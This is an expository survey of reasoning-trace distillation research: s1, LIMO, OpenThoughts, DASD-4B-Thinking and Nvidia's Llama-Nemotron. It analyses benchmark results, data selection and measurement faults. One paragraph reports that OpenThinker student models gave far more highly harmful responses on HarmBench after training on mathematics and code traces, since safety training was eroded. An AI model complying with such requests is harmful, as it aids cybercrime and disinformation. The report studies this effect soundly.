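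Lengthening the reasoning by adding "Wait" had erratic results. s1's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem. When Wu added a "Wait" to the output of DeepSeek's 32B student, 98.9% of its answers stayed the same, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote that it would check its work and then repeated its previous response word for word.

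*Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of model, trained by RL with a fixed token limit. Forcing that model to continue added about 2,600 tokens to its average AIME answer, but its accuracy had already levelled off at a limit of 16,000 tokens.

### The same questions with R1's traces

Replacing the teacher improved s1 much more than adding "Wait" did. A week after releasing s1, the team had DeepSeek-R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and trained the same starting model on the new traces to produce s1.1. The share of correct answers in the training set rose from 53.6% to 63.0%.

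| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 56.6 | 92.6 |
| s1 with four "Wait"s | 56.7 | 36.7 | 58.6 | 92.2 |
| s1.1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 94.4 |
| s1.1 with two "Wait"s | 56.7 | 50.0 | 63.6 | 95.4 |

Trained on R1's traces, the student solved seven more AIME 2025 problems than s1 had. Adding extra "Wait"s to this student's reasoning changed neither of its AIME scores. The team also tried traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and reports, without figures, that they worked less well than R1's.

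On AIME 2025, s1.1 matches DeepSeek's own 32B student, which was trained on 800 times as many examples and scores 49.6% in the team's comparison. But in the same comparison, that student scores 58.3% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek measured 72.6%. Different test settings could easily explain the tie, so it doesn't show that the other 799,000 examples had no benefit.

### LIMO's 817 examples

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), short for "less is more for reasoning", made a stronger claim for careful selection. The Shanghai group started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept 817. The figures below come from the paper's first version. The project's page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025) lists a revised version from July 2025 with a new set of 800 examples.

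The team used models for most of the filtering. It first dropped problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts. It then had stronger models, including R1 and DeepSeek's 32B student, attempt the remaining problems many times, and kept only those that even these models often failed to solve. Finally, it balanced the selection across topics.

Some of LIMO's solutions were official or written by human experts, and others came from R1, DeepSeek's 32B student and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself. Ye and colleagues discarded solutions with wrong answers, read through the rest together and agreed on what made a good one: more detail at the difficult steps, ideas introduced gradually, and very frequent checking. They then applied these criteria using a mixture of fixed rules and a language model. LIMO is therefore not purely trace distillation, and they don't report what share of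 the solutions people wrote.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 40.6 |
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 94.8 | 15.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.0 | 66.7 | 18.7 |
| Chinese high-school league, 2024 | 27.3 | 75.4 | 48.1 |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 41.2 | 44.9 | 3.7 |

LIMO improved on the Chinese competition even though its training set had no problems in Chinese. It also improved on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, even though all 817 training problems are mathematical, but that gain is probably inflated. Ye and colleagues measured QwQ-32B-Preview at 65.1% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 54.5%. If Ye and colleagues' set-up added about ten points to the scores of models that write long answers, LIMO's real gain in science was closer to s1's.

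Ye and colleagues attribute the results to the quality of their examples. When they trained the starting model on 114,000 R1 traces from the OpenThoughts project, it reached only 50.2% on AIME and 80.6% on MATH-500. But other groups got above 90% on MATH-500 from the same starting model with far fewer R1 traces, so the larger run may simply have gone badly.

Smaller experiments within the paper give better support. The team graded different solutions to the same 500 problems from 1 to 5, and training on the best-graded solutions instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME. The team also compared three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, all with R1's solutions. Training on the hardest set, made up of old AIME problems, brought the student to 51.5%, only about six points below LIMO, with 500 examples instead of 817 and without LIMO's elaborate selection of solutions.

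Later work gives more reason to doubt that LIMO's particular selection criteria are essential. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's examples with a set labelled "low quality" and found that training on the low-quality set gave clearly better results on AIME 2024 and 2025. Those experiments also added noise to the inputs, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

### The same examples on an older model

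For anyone deciding whether to release a model, the paper's most useful experiment varied the starting model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, from an earlier generation of Alibaba's models, on the same 817 examples. This model has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but Alibaba had pretrained it on poorer data, especially in mathematics and code.

| Starting model | AIME before | AIME after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
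|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | not reported | 10.0 | not reported | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5 | 57.1 | 79.4 | 94.8 |

Ye and colleagues emphasise the gaps between the newer and older models after training, 47 points on AIME and 34 on MATH-500. But even before training, the newer model outscored the trained older model on both tests. The gaps therefore don't measure how much the traces helped each model. That would require the older model's scores before training, which the paper doesn't give.

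On AIME this doesn't matter much. A score can't be lower than zero, so the older model gained at most 10 points, while the better-pretrained newer model gained 40.6 from the same traces, at least four times as much.

On MATH-500, either model may have gained more. The newer one gained 15.4 points, and the older one gained more than that if it started below 45%. The older model may have learned just as much from the traces, with the benefit showing on problems easy enough for it to solve. AI Paper Delta's *LIMO*, a summary of the revised paper, gives similar AIME scores after training, 9.2% for the older model and 63.3% for the newer one, but no starting score for the older model.

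The difference on AIME may have causes other than pretraining. Alibaba also changed how it turned its base models into assistants between the two generations. LIMO selected problems that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model couldn't solve, and these may have been too hard for Qwen1.5 to learn much from. None of these experiments trained Qwen1.5 on easier problems or more traces.

### Altering the content and the structure of traces

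*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested what a student model learns from a small set of traces. Li, Cao and colleagues, a Berkeley group that had earlier released the reasoning model Sky-T1, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces by QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training on copies of the traces that they had damaged in different ways.

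Some alterations changed the content but kept the order of the reasoning. The team used traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced digits at random (which can produce lines such as "1 + 1 = 3"), or removed sentences with words such as "wait" and "but". Other alterations changed the structure. A language model split each trace into steps at every backtrack, self-check or change of direction. The team then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other traces, but left the final written-out solution intact.

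The table shows average scores on four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024 and MATH-500. The last column gives the share of the original 9.6-point gain that remained after the damage.

| Training traces | Average score | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 | – |
| Unaltered | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers only | 63.1 | 67% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 55% |
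| All digits random | 2.7 | below start |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | below start |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 | below start |

The content of the traces matters, though the student model can learn from traces with a surprising amount of error. Li and colleagues conclude that content has minimal impact and that structure is what counts, but training on traces with wrong answers lowered the final score by 3.2 points, a third of what the training had added. With 70% of the digits random, almost half the gain disappeared, and with all of them random the model could no longer do mathematics. Many of the wrong-answer traces probably also contained long stretches of sound reasoning before the mistake.

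The evidence on structure is stronger. Shuffling two thirds of the steps in the traces removes nearly all the gain, although every step is still good mathematics on the right topic. Students trained on shuffled traces wrote answers as long as before, with just as many phrases such as "Alternatively", but used these phrases where they made no sense. More than 92% of their responses began by correcting or reconsidering something when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on traces with replaced steps would announce a "Case 2" with no Case 1.

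These results show that the student learns more than how to write longer answers. Length matters, since the student trained on intact traces wrote about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 825 for the starting model. But a long answer helps only if each step builds on the one before it.

Training on short solutions, by contrast, lowered scores. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on brief worked solutions from NuminaMath, its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Ye and colleagues found that training on 100,000 such solutions cut the AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%. A developer who tried fine-tuning on ordinary worked solutions before a release would have concluded that the model could not do any better.

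### Was the ability already there?

s1 and LIMO both explain their results by arguing that the starting model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that the traces bring this ability out. The idea extends a 2023 finding from a project called LIMA that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. LIMO adds two conditions: the model must already have the relevant knowledge, and the examples must show it how to use that knowledge at length.

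Yang (2026), one of the s1 authors, goes further in the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, arguing that pretraining sets the ceiling on a model's capabilities and that no later training can "elicit a capability that was never acquired during pretraining".

Several results are evidence against the alternative explanation that the student learns mathematics from the teacher. Nearly half of s1's training answers were wrong, and Li and colleagues' students kept most of their gain when half the digits in their training traces were random. Li and colleagues also got similar scores with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and, according to earlier studies, is poor at teaching new facts. In LIMO's comparison of easy and hard training problems, AIME scores differed by 16%, so the student trained on 500 easy problems must have scored 35% or more, at least twice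 the starting score. Solutions to easy problems are very unlikely to have contained the mathematics needed for an AIME exam.

Another possibility is that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, the starting model, included the AIME 2024 problems, and that training on traces helped the model recall them. The exam took place in early 2024, months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5. But LIMO scored 44.6% and s1.1 scored 50.0% on the next exam, held in February 2025 after that release, and these results rule out recall as the main explanation. Both scores are lower than those for 2024, so the pretraining data may still have included some of the older problems.

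The most direct evidence comes from sampling the starting model many times. Li and colleagues had it write up to 128 answers to each of the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The starting model needed between 2 and 16 answers per problem to match the trained model's score with one. This means it could already produce many of the correct solutions, but not reliably.

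The starting model also couldn't identify which of its answers were right. When the s1 team took a majority vote among up to 64 of its answers on AIME, the score stayed below s1's. The traces may have taught the student mainly to detect when an attempt is failing and to try another within the same answer. This would fit the finding that the order of the steps matters so much. DeepSeek's RL run on the base version of the same model is also consistent with a hidden ability, since it reached 47% on AIME without teacher traces.

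If the ability to reason was already present in Qwen2.5, it may be there because somebody trained it in, knowingly or not, rather than because it arises from pretraining by itself. Alibaba had deliberately put more mathematics and code into Qwen2.5, and the web text of the time may have included reasoning traces from other models, as DeepSeek found in its own data. Wherever the ability came from, a test that scores only a released model's first attempts would miss it.

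A few traces are not enough to reveal all a model can do. Li and colleagues found that their student models kept improving as they went from 4,000 to 64,000 R1 traces. They also trained eight different starting models on 17,000 traces, and the benefit varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved fewer than 10% of the OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts at each, and training on the traces improved it only marginally.

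The hypothesis implies that Llama-3.1-8B had little hidden ability to bring out. Yet after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples, it reached 50.4% on AIME 2024. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the ability was there but needed more traces to emerge, but then the hypothesis no longer predicts how far a given model can improve. Before releasing a model, a developer can check for hidden ability with repeated sampling and a trial run on a thousand traces, both of which take little compute. The Llama case shows that a model can do poorly on both checks and still improve greatly later.

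## OpenThoughts, from 17,000 to 1.2 million traces

Like Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained little from one set of traces and a great deal from another. In January 2025, Bespoke Labs, a company that makes tools for producing training data, trained it on 17,000 of R1's traces. In a later test, the trained model did no better on AIME 2024 than the original. By June, a project called OpenThoughts had trained the same starting model on 1.2 million traces and raised its score from 15.0% to 69.0%.

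OpenThoughts is a collaboration of researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, Bespoke Labs and more than a dozen other institutions. It publishes its training sets, which DeepSeek did not do. Its main paper, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training set.

### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

The project's first recipe came from Sky-T1, a model that the NovaSky team at Berkeley released in early January 2025, before R1 was available. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* describes about 17,000 traces from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview, with roughly 10,000 in mathematics and 5,000 in programming. The team discarded traces with wrong answers and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the rest in a tidier format. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 19 hours on eight H100 chips and cost about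 $450. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, closing 80% of the gap to the teacher's 50.0%.

Bespoke Labs repeated the recipe within days of R1's release, using R1 as the teacher. It skipped the rewriting and checked the mathematics answers with a language model, which kept more of the correct traces. Generating the traces took an hour and a half. The 32B student in *Bespoke-Stratos* scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, 20 points more than Sky-T1. DeepSeek's own 32B student scored 66.7% on the same test after training on 47 times as many examples. Most of the 20 points presumably come from the better teacher, though the new checker may also have helped.

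The same 17,000 traces did far less for the 7B model. NovaSky had seen only modest improvements at 7B and 14B, and found that its smaller students often repeated themselves. Bespoke Labs reported a rise from 10.0% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, or three more problems. But when Guha and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, the student scored 14.3% and the untrained model 15.0%. In an earlier test by the same project, reported in Open Thoughts' model card *OpenThinker-7B*, the student scored 22.7%. The 7B model's true gain is therefore between zero and two or three problems, while the 32B model solved about 14 more than NovaSky had measured before training.

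### Four training sets for one 7B model

The project counts Bespoke-Stratos as its first generation and has produced three more. All four 7B students started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The LiveCodeBench column covers problems from May 2023 to May 2024.

| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
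| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Open Thoughts released the second set, OpenThoughts-114K, on 28 January 2025, six days after Bespoke-Stratos. It has 89,000 traces in mathematics, 20,000 in code, and a few thousand in science and puzzles, all from R1. The builders removed traces with wrong answers, except in science. For the third set, OpenThoughts2-1M, they tried 26 sources of questions and kept the best. They also added 600,000 checked traces from OpenR1-Math, a public collection by Hugging Face. The fourth set, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, resulted from the 1,000 experiments and has a different teacher.

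All of these runs started from the same model, which Alibaba had published in September 2024. The weights people downloaded that autumn could therefore already have been trained to reach every result in the table. A tester who tried trace distillation in January 2025, using the best public trace set available for a model of this size, could have concluded that it added nothing on AIME.

The later sets are both larger and better designed, but one of the project's side experiments helps separate the effects of size and design. The team trained the same starting model on 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, slightly fewer than OpenThinker-7B had used. The resulting model scored 54.3% on AIME 2024, compared with OpenThinker-7B's 29.3%. The newer recipe therefore added 25 points at nearly equal size, and the other 1.1 million examples added about 15 more. The team had used AIME 2024 to choose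 the recipe, so that score may overstate the recipe's benefit, but the newer set also led by 16 points on AIME 2025, which the team had not used to choose it.

### Choosing the questions

Guha and colleagues built their pipeline one step at a time, choosing the best option at each step before moving to the next. To test each option, they used it to produce 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They ran separate experiments for mathematics, code and science questions. Having R1 write the traces for one set of 31,600 examples cost about $300.

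The source of the questions strongly affected the students' scores. The team compared 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science, with R1 answering every question. The best code source overall was Code Golf, an online forum where people compete to solve puzzles in as few characters as possible. Students trained on its questions averaged 38.8% over the eight tests, while those trained on questions about database queries averaged 21.6%. The untrained model averages about 31% on the same tests, so training on 31,600 R1 traces about database queries made it considerably worse.

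Human-written questions had no clear advantage over generated ones. On the mathematics tests, a student trained on questions written by a language model scored 58.8%, and one trained on real competition problems scored 58.5%. Even good mathematics traces could lower scores in other subjects. The student trained on the best mathematics source averaged 12.4% on the three code tests, compared with about 17% before training.

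Next the team tried combining sources, keeping the total at 31,600 examples. For code, the best two sources gave an average score of 41.3%, the best four gave 38.6%, and the best sixteen gave 36.4%. Using only one or two sources also worked best for mathematics and science.

Choosing hard questions within a source helped further. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty and the team kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, a small model answered each question directly, and the team kept those with the longest answers. Compared with random selection, these filters added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code. They also beat the cheaper statistical filters that developers commonly use to clean pretraining data.

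### Sixteen answers per question

A few sources soon run out of good questions, so the team tested having the teacher answer each question several times, and found little or no loss in quality. In science, a set with 16 answers per question averaged 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for a set of the same size with one answer per question. In mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. The team chose 16 throughout because it produces the most examples from each source. According to a diagram in the conference version of *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, the 1.2 million examples come from only about 75,000 questions.

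Checking the answers turned out not to matter much. For these experiments the team generated twice as many answers as it needed, applied a filter and sampled 31,600 from what remained. These are some of the results for mathematics traces:

| Filter | Average of eight tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None, with all 63,200 answers | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
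| Answers a GPT model judged correct | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0 | 64.5 |

Keeping only the answers judged correct gave a slightly lower score than keeping a random half. Dropping traces with long paragraphs, as DeepSeek had done to make its data readable, lowered the score by 3.6 points. In code and science, some filters scored higher than the random half, but none clearly beat training on everything, so OpenThoughts3 does not check answers.

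This fits the s1 result, where nearly half of the training answers were wrong. Checking might do harm because the teacher fails most often on hard problems. A correctness filter therefore removes more of these, though the question filters had just selected them. Checks can also remove useful questions that a program can't verify. When the team took proof questions out of OpenThoughts-114K for this reason, the student's average fell from 41.9% to 39.4%.

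The advice to skip checking traces may not apply to larger students, since nearly all the pipeline experiments used the 7B model. The team also trained students on OpenThoughts-114K and on an unchecked version of it. The 7B student scored 45.0% after training on the unchecked traces and 41.9% after training on the checked ones, but the 32B student scored higher with checked traces, 64.5% to 62.1%.

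Shortening the traces, however, lowered the student's score. The team cut the passages of self-reflection from 12,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, which reduced their average length from 11,600 tokens to about 300. A student trained on the shortened traces scored 5.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.0% for one trained on the intact traces and 15.0% with no training. When the team instead dropped only the traces longer than 8,192 tokens, the score was 22.0%, although this also made the training set smaller.

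### QwQ-32B as a better teacher than R1

Most builders of public trace sets used R1 because they assumed that the strongest available model would make the best teacher. Guha and colleagues tested R1 against two smaller models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The table gives the students' average scores across all eight tests and, for those trained on mathematics traces, across the mathematics tests alone.

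| Teacher | Code traces, all tests | Mathematics traces, all tests | Mathematics traces, mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 | 71.6 |
| R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 | 49.0 |

R1 and QwQ-32B have similar averages over the project's twelve tests, 65.3% and 64.2%, though the paper presents QwQ-32B as a weaker teacher beating a stronger one. R1 is far ahead on some tests, such as an Indian engineering entrance exam, where it scores 92.3% to QwQ-32B's 69.9%. But QwQ-32B is slightly better on both AIME exams, which test mathematics, the subject where its traces helped most.

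Phi-4-reasoning-plus is better evidence that a model's own scores don't predict how useful its traces are for training. It ties with R1 on AIME 2024, at 76.0%, yet training on 31,600 of its mathematics traces raised the student's average on the mathematics tests by only a few points, from about 46%. The team's comparison on the s1 questions also supports this. Claude 3.7 scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 in the team's own test, but a student trained on its traces scored only 40.0%, while students trained on traces from R1 and from Gemini each scored 56.7%.

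QwQ-32B belongs to the same family as the student, so its way of writing may be easier for the student to learn. That would explain the result, but the experiments don't test it. A student's score can depend on which of several comparable teachers wrote the traces, so a developer who wants to know how far outsiders could improve a model can't assume that the strongest teacher gives the highest score.

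### Had the curves flattened?

The team trained students on subsets of OpenThoughts3, from around a thousand examples to the full set. At every size, these students did better on average than students trained on other public sets, including s1 and LIMO's. The table compares the model before this training with students trained on 100,000 examples and on all 1.2 million.

| Test | Untrained | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
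|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH-500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

Scores on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond had nearly levelled off by 100,000 examples. AIME scores kept rising, but more slowly. On AIME 2024, the first 100,000 examples added 39 points and the next 1.1 million added 15. On LiveCodeBench, most of the gain came after 100,000 examples, partly because the score dipped at that point. The team traced the dip entirely to the easy problems, while scores on the medium and hard ones kept rising.

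Guha and colleagues leave open whether a student stops improving at its teacher's level. OpenThinker3-7B was about nine points short of its teacher, QwQ-32B, on both AIME exams, but beat it on the Indian entrance exam by 72.4% to 69.9%. On a narrow task, filtering the teacher's output can also produce a student that beats the teacher. In a separate experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, using R1's traces on 2,000 cases and keeping only those that matched experts' labels. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 82.8%, while R1 scored 73.9%. When the team instead kept the traces that agreed with R1's own majority vote, which required no expert labels, the student still reached 81.9%.

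The team also trained a model from outside Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same 100,000 examples, and its AIME 2024 score rose by 32 points to 37.0%. That gain falls between the marginal one Li and colleagues got from 17,000 traces and the larger one DeepSeek got from 800,000, so the Llama model apparently needed more traces than Qwen before it improved much.

A set of this size costs much more than s1's. Generating the 1.2 million traces with QwQ-32B took 22,000 GPU hours on H100-class chips, and one training run took another 25,000 on older A100s. At the $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek assumed, the total is about $94,000, or somewhat less if A100s are cheaper. Anyone can now download the traces and pay only to train another model on them.

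### The tests the team held back

The team judged 1,000 experiments by eight tests, so some of its choices were bound to suit those tests. It set aside four others to use only at the end: AIME 2025; HMMT, a high-school mathematics competition held in February 2025; LiveCodeBench problems from June 2024 to January 2025; and 512 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields.

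| Test | Untrained | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| HMMT | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 | 47.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2024–25 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 | 67.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

On the three mathematics and code tests, the student closed between 70% and 89% of the gap to its teacher. Both competitions took place after the starting model's release. The team also filtered out training questions that resembled test questions. The filter missed only 12 of 3,092 test questions that the team had deliberately copied or reworded to check it. These gains therefore probably don't come from memorized problems or from tuning the recipe to the test.

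On Humanity's Last Exam, the student scored 2.5 points below the untrained model, a difference small enough that chance could explain much of it. QwQ-32B, the teacher, did no better than the student, so it had no higher accuracy to pass on through its traces. R1 scored only 14.3%. Learning to reason at length did not by itself help a 7B model with specialist questions this difficult, but this result can't show whether traces from a teacher that could answer them would have helped.

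The students also became more willing to help with harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for help with harms such as cybercrime and disinformation, GPT-4o gave the highest harm rating to 14.5% of the starting model's responses, compared with 36.8% for OpenThinker-7B, 42.8% for OpenThinker2-7B and 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. The team included no safety examples in the latest training set. Some of the rise may reflect more capable answers instead of fewer refusals, since a vague reply is less likely to get the top rating. Either way, training on traces about mathematics, code and science unintentionally undid much of Alibaba's safety training.

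### The 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond

According to the paper's abstract, OpenThinker3-7B scores 20.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's student model of the same size. That gap depends on a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model, which scored much higher in every other measurement on the benchmark.

| Measurement | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Lead of OpenThinker3-7B (53.7) |
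|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Guha and colleagues, appendix, 43 runs | 48.8 | 4.9 |
| Open Thoughts, model card | 46.9 | 6.8 |
| Bespoke Labs | 44.9 | 8.8 |
| Guha and colleagues, main results, 3 runs | 33.2 | 20.5 |

Two rows come from the same paper but differ by almost 16 points, which is too much to be chance on 198 questions. The higher score also fits better with the rest of the main results, which include two models that other groups had made from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by RL on mathematics and code. Those models score 52.9% and 50.2% on GPQA Diamond. If the lower score were right, both would have had to gain at least 17 points in science from training on other subjects.

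The most likely cause is a fault in the prompt or in the program that reads the answers. Elsewhere in the paper, the team tests Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano with and without its usual opening instruction. Leaving the instruction out lowers its GPQA Diamond score from 55.9% to 23.2% but raises its AIME 2024 score. The lower GPQA score is worse than random guessing, probably because the program could no longer find the model's answers, not because the model lost its knowledge of science.

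The same problem may have lowered the starting model's score on GPQA Diamond. The paper reports 24.6%, about what random guessing would score, but Bespoke Labs measured 33.3% and Alibaba reports 36.4%. If so, OpenThinker3-7B's gain is probably 17 to 20 points, not 29.

The published version, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and its abstract still gives the 20.5 points. The version submitted for review has the same 33.2% in its main results. Correcting this one score would only reduce OpenThinker3-7B's average lead over the twelve tests from 12.4 points to about 11, so it is still the better model. Its lead on the science test is better read as around five points.

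### DASD-4B-Thinking and the criticism of plain fine-tuning

OpenThoughts improved the training data but didn't change the training method. In January 2026, Yan, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud argued in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* that the method was also at fault. They observed that projects like this focus on filtering traces and give little attention to how the student differs from the teacher. They made three criticisms.

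- **Narrow samples.** A few random traces cover only a small part of what the teacher might write.
- **Misleading updates.** SFT raises the probability of every token in a trace, even where the student already rates it too highly. Suppose the teacher would write "wait" at some point one time in ten, and the student four times in ten. If the sampled trace happens to contain "wait", training pushes the student above 40%, further from the teacher. Over many traces the other nine cases would correct this, but a long trace seldom passes through exactly the same point twice.
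- **Exposure bias.** During training, the student always continues the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes, and small deviations can build up over thousands of tokens.

The group addresses each problem in training its model, DASD-4B-Thinking. The student trains first on traces sampled at a low temperature, which keeps the teacher close to its most probable wording, and then on more varied traces sampled at a higher one. The group favours traces with many sentences to which the teacher assigns a high probability and the student a low one, since training on them moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In a short final stage, the student starts a solution and the teacher takes over partway through.

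The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and the teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The three stages used about 105,000, 330,000 and 12,700 examples. The total, about 448,000, is a little over a third of the number in OpenThoughts3. LiveCodeBench here refers only to problems from February to May 2025.

| Stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
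| Starting model | 47.4 | 35.1 | 62.5 |
| After low-temperature traces | 74.0 | 50.6 | 67.7 |
| After high-temperature traces | 83.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| After the mixed stage | 83.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

DASD-4B-Thinking scores 30 points more on AIME 2025 than OpenThinker3-7B, with fewer parameters and fewer examples. Much of that difference comes from its starting model, which already scored 47.4%, compared with 8.0% for OpenThinker3-7B's starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenThinker3-7B gained more over its starting model (45 points, compared with 36 for DASD-4B-Thinking), though a model that starts higher has less room to improve. Yan and colleagues also allowed answers of up to 102,400 tokens, about three times the limit in the OpenThoughts tests.

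The group's own controls show how much the new methods add. Plain SFT on 50,000 randomly sampled mathematics traces, the approach it criticises, raised the starting model's score on AIME 2025 to between 71.9% and 76.1%, depending on the temperature. With 100,000 traces, the score was 78.9%, and moving from low to high temperature with the same number gave 81.3%. Choosing traces by how far teacher and student disagreed added two or three points at equal dataset size, and the mixed stage added 0.3. Each of these improvements is less than one AIME problem, although averaging 64 answers per problem makes them steadier than improvements measured from a single run.

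The criticisms may well be right, but most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning on a good teacher's traces. Alibaba had already published a reasoning version of the same 4B model, which scores 81.3% on AIME 2025 and 65.8% on GPQA Diamond. DASD-4B-Thinking scores only two or three points higher than that version on those tests, but 12 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

The same traces also worked on a larger model. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on the 105,000 low-temperature examples they had selected for the 4B student. It reached 86.7% on AIME 2025 and 72.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 85.0% and 66.0% for Alibaba's reasoning version of that model.

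## Nvidia's reasoning versions of Llama

The chip company Nvidia applied trace distillation to much larger models than the university groups had used. It started from three of Meta's Llama models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model when Meta released it on 23 July 2024. The *Llama 3.1-405B* page from the research group Epoch AI places it second among the 67 models the group was tracking at the time.

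Nvidia (2025) announced the two smaller reasoning models, Nano and Super, on 18 March. The largest, Ultra, followed about three weeks later. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made all three.

| Nvidia's model | Parameters | Starting model | Meta's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 |
| Super | 49 billion | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | December 2024 |
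| Ultra | 253 billion | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | July 2024 |

### Compressing the two larger models

Nvidia first made the two larger models smaller and faster. Each layer of a Llama model has an attention part, which relates a token to the earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Nvidia trained several substitutes for every layer that needed less computation and imitated the original's output. Some had no attention part, and others had a narrower feed-forward part. A program then picked one version of each layer to get the best quality within set limits on memory and speed. In Ultra, removing attention left several feed-forward parts in a row, and Nvidia merged these into fewer, wider ones that a chip can compute in parallel. Super runs on a single H100 chip and Ultra on eight.

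The substitutes didn't fit together perfectly, so both models needed more training to recover. Super trained on 40 billion tokens using classic distillation. Ultra trained on 65 billion the same way, followed by 88 billion tokens of further pretraining. DeepSeek's students, by comparison, trained on about 13 billion tokens in total.

The extra pretraining makes Ultra's results harder to interpret. Before Nvidia began fine-tuning it on traces, Ultra scored 80.4% on MATH-500, compared with 69.6% for the Llama model it came from, so its final improvement over Llama can't all come from trace distillation.

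### Almost four million traces

Nvidia assembled 33 million examples for fine-tuning, of which about 3.9 million were reasoning traces written by R1.

| Domain | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,225,427 | 19,840,970 |
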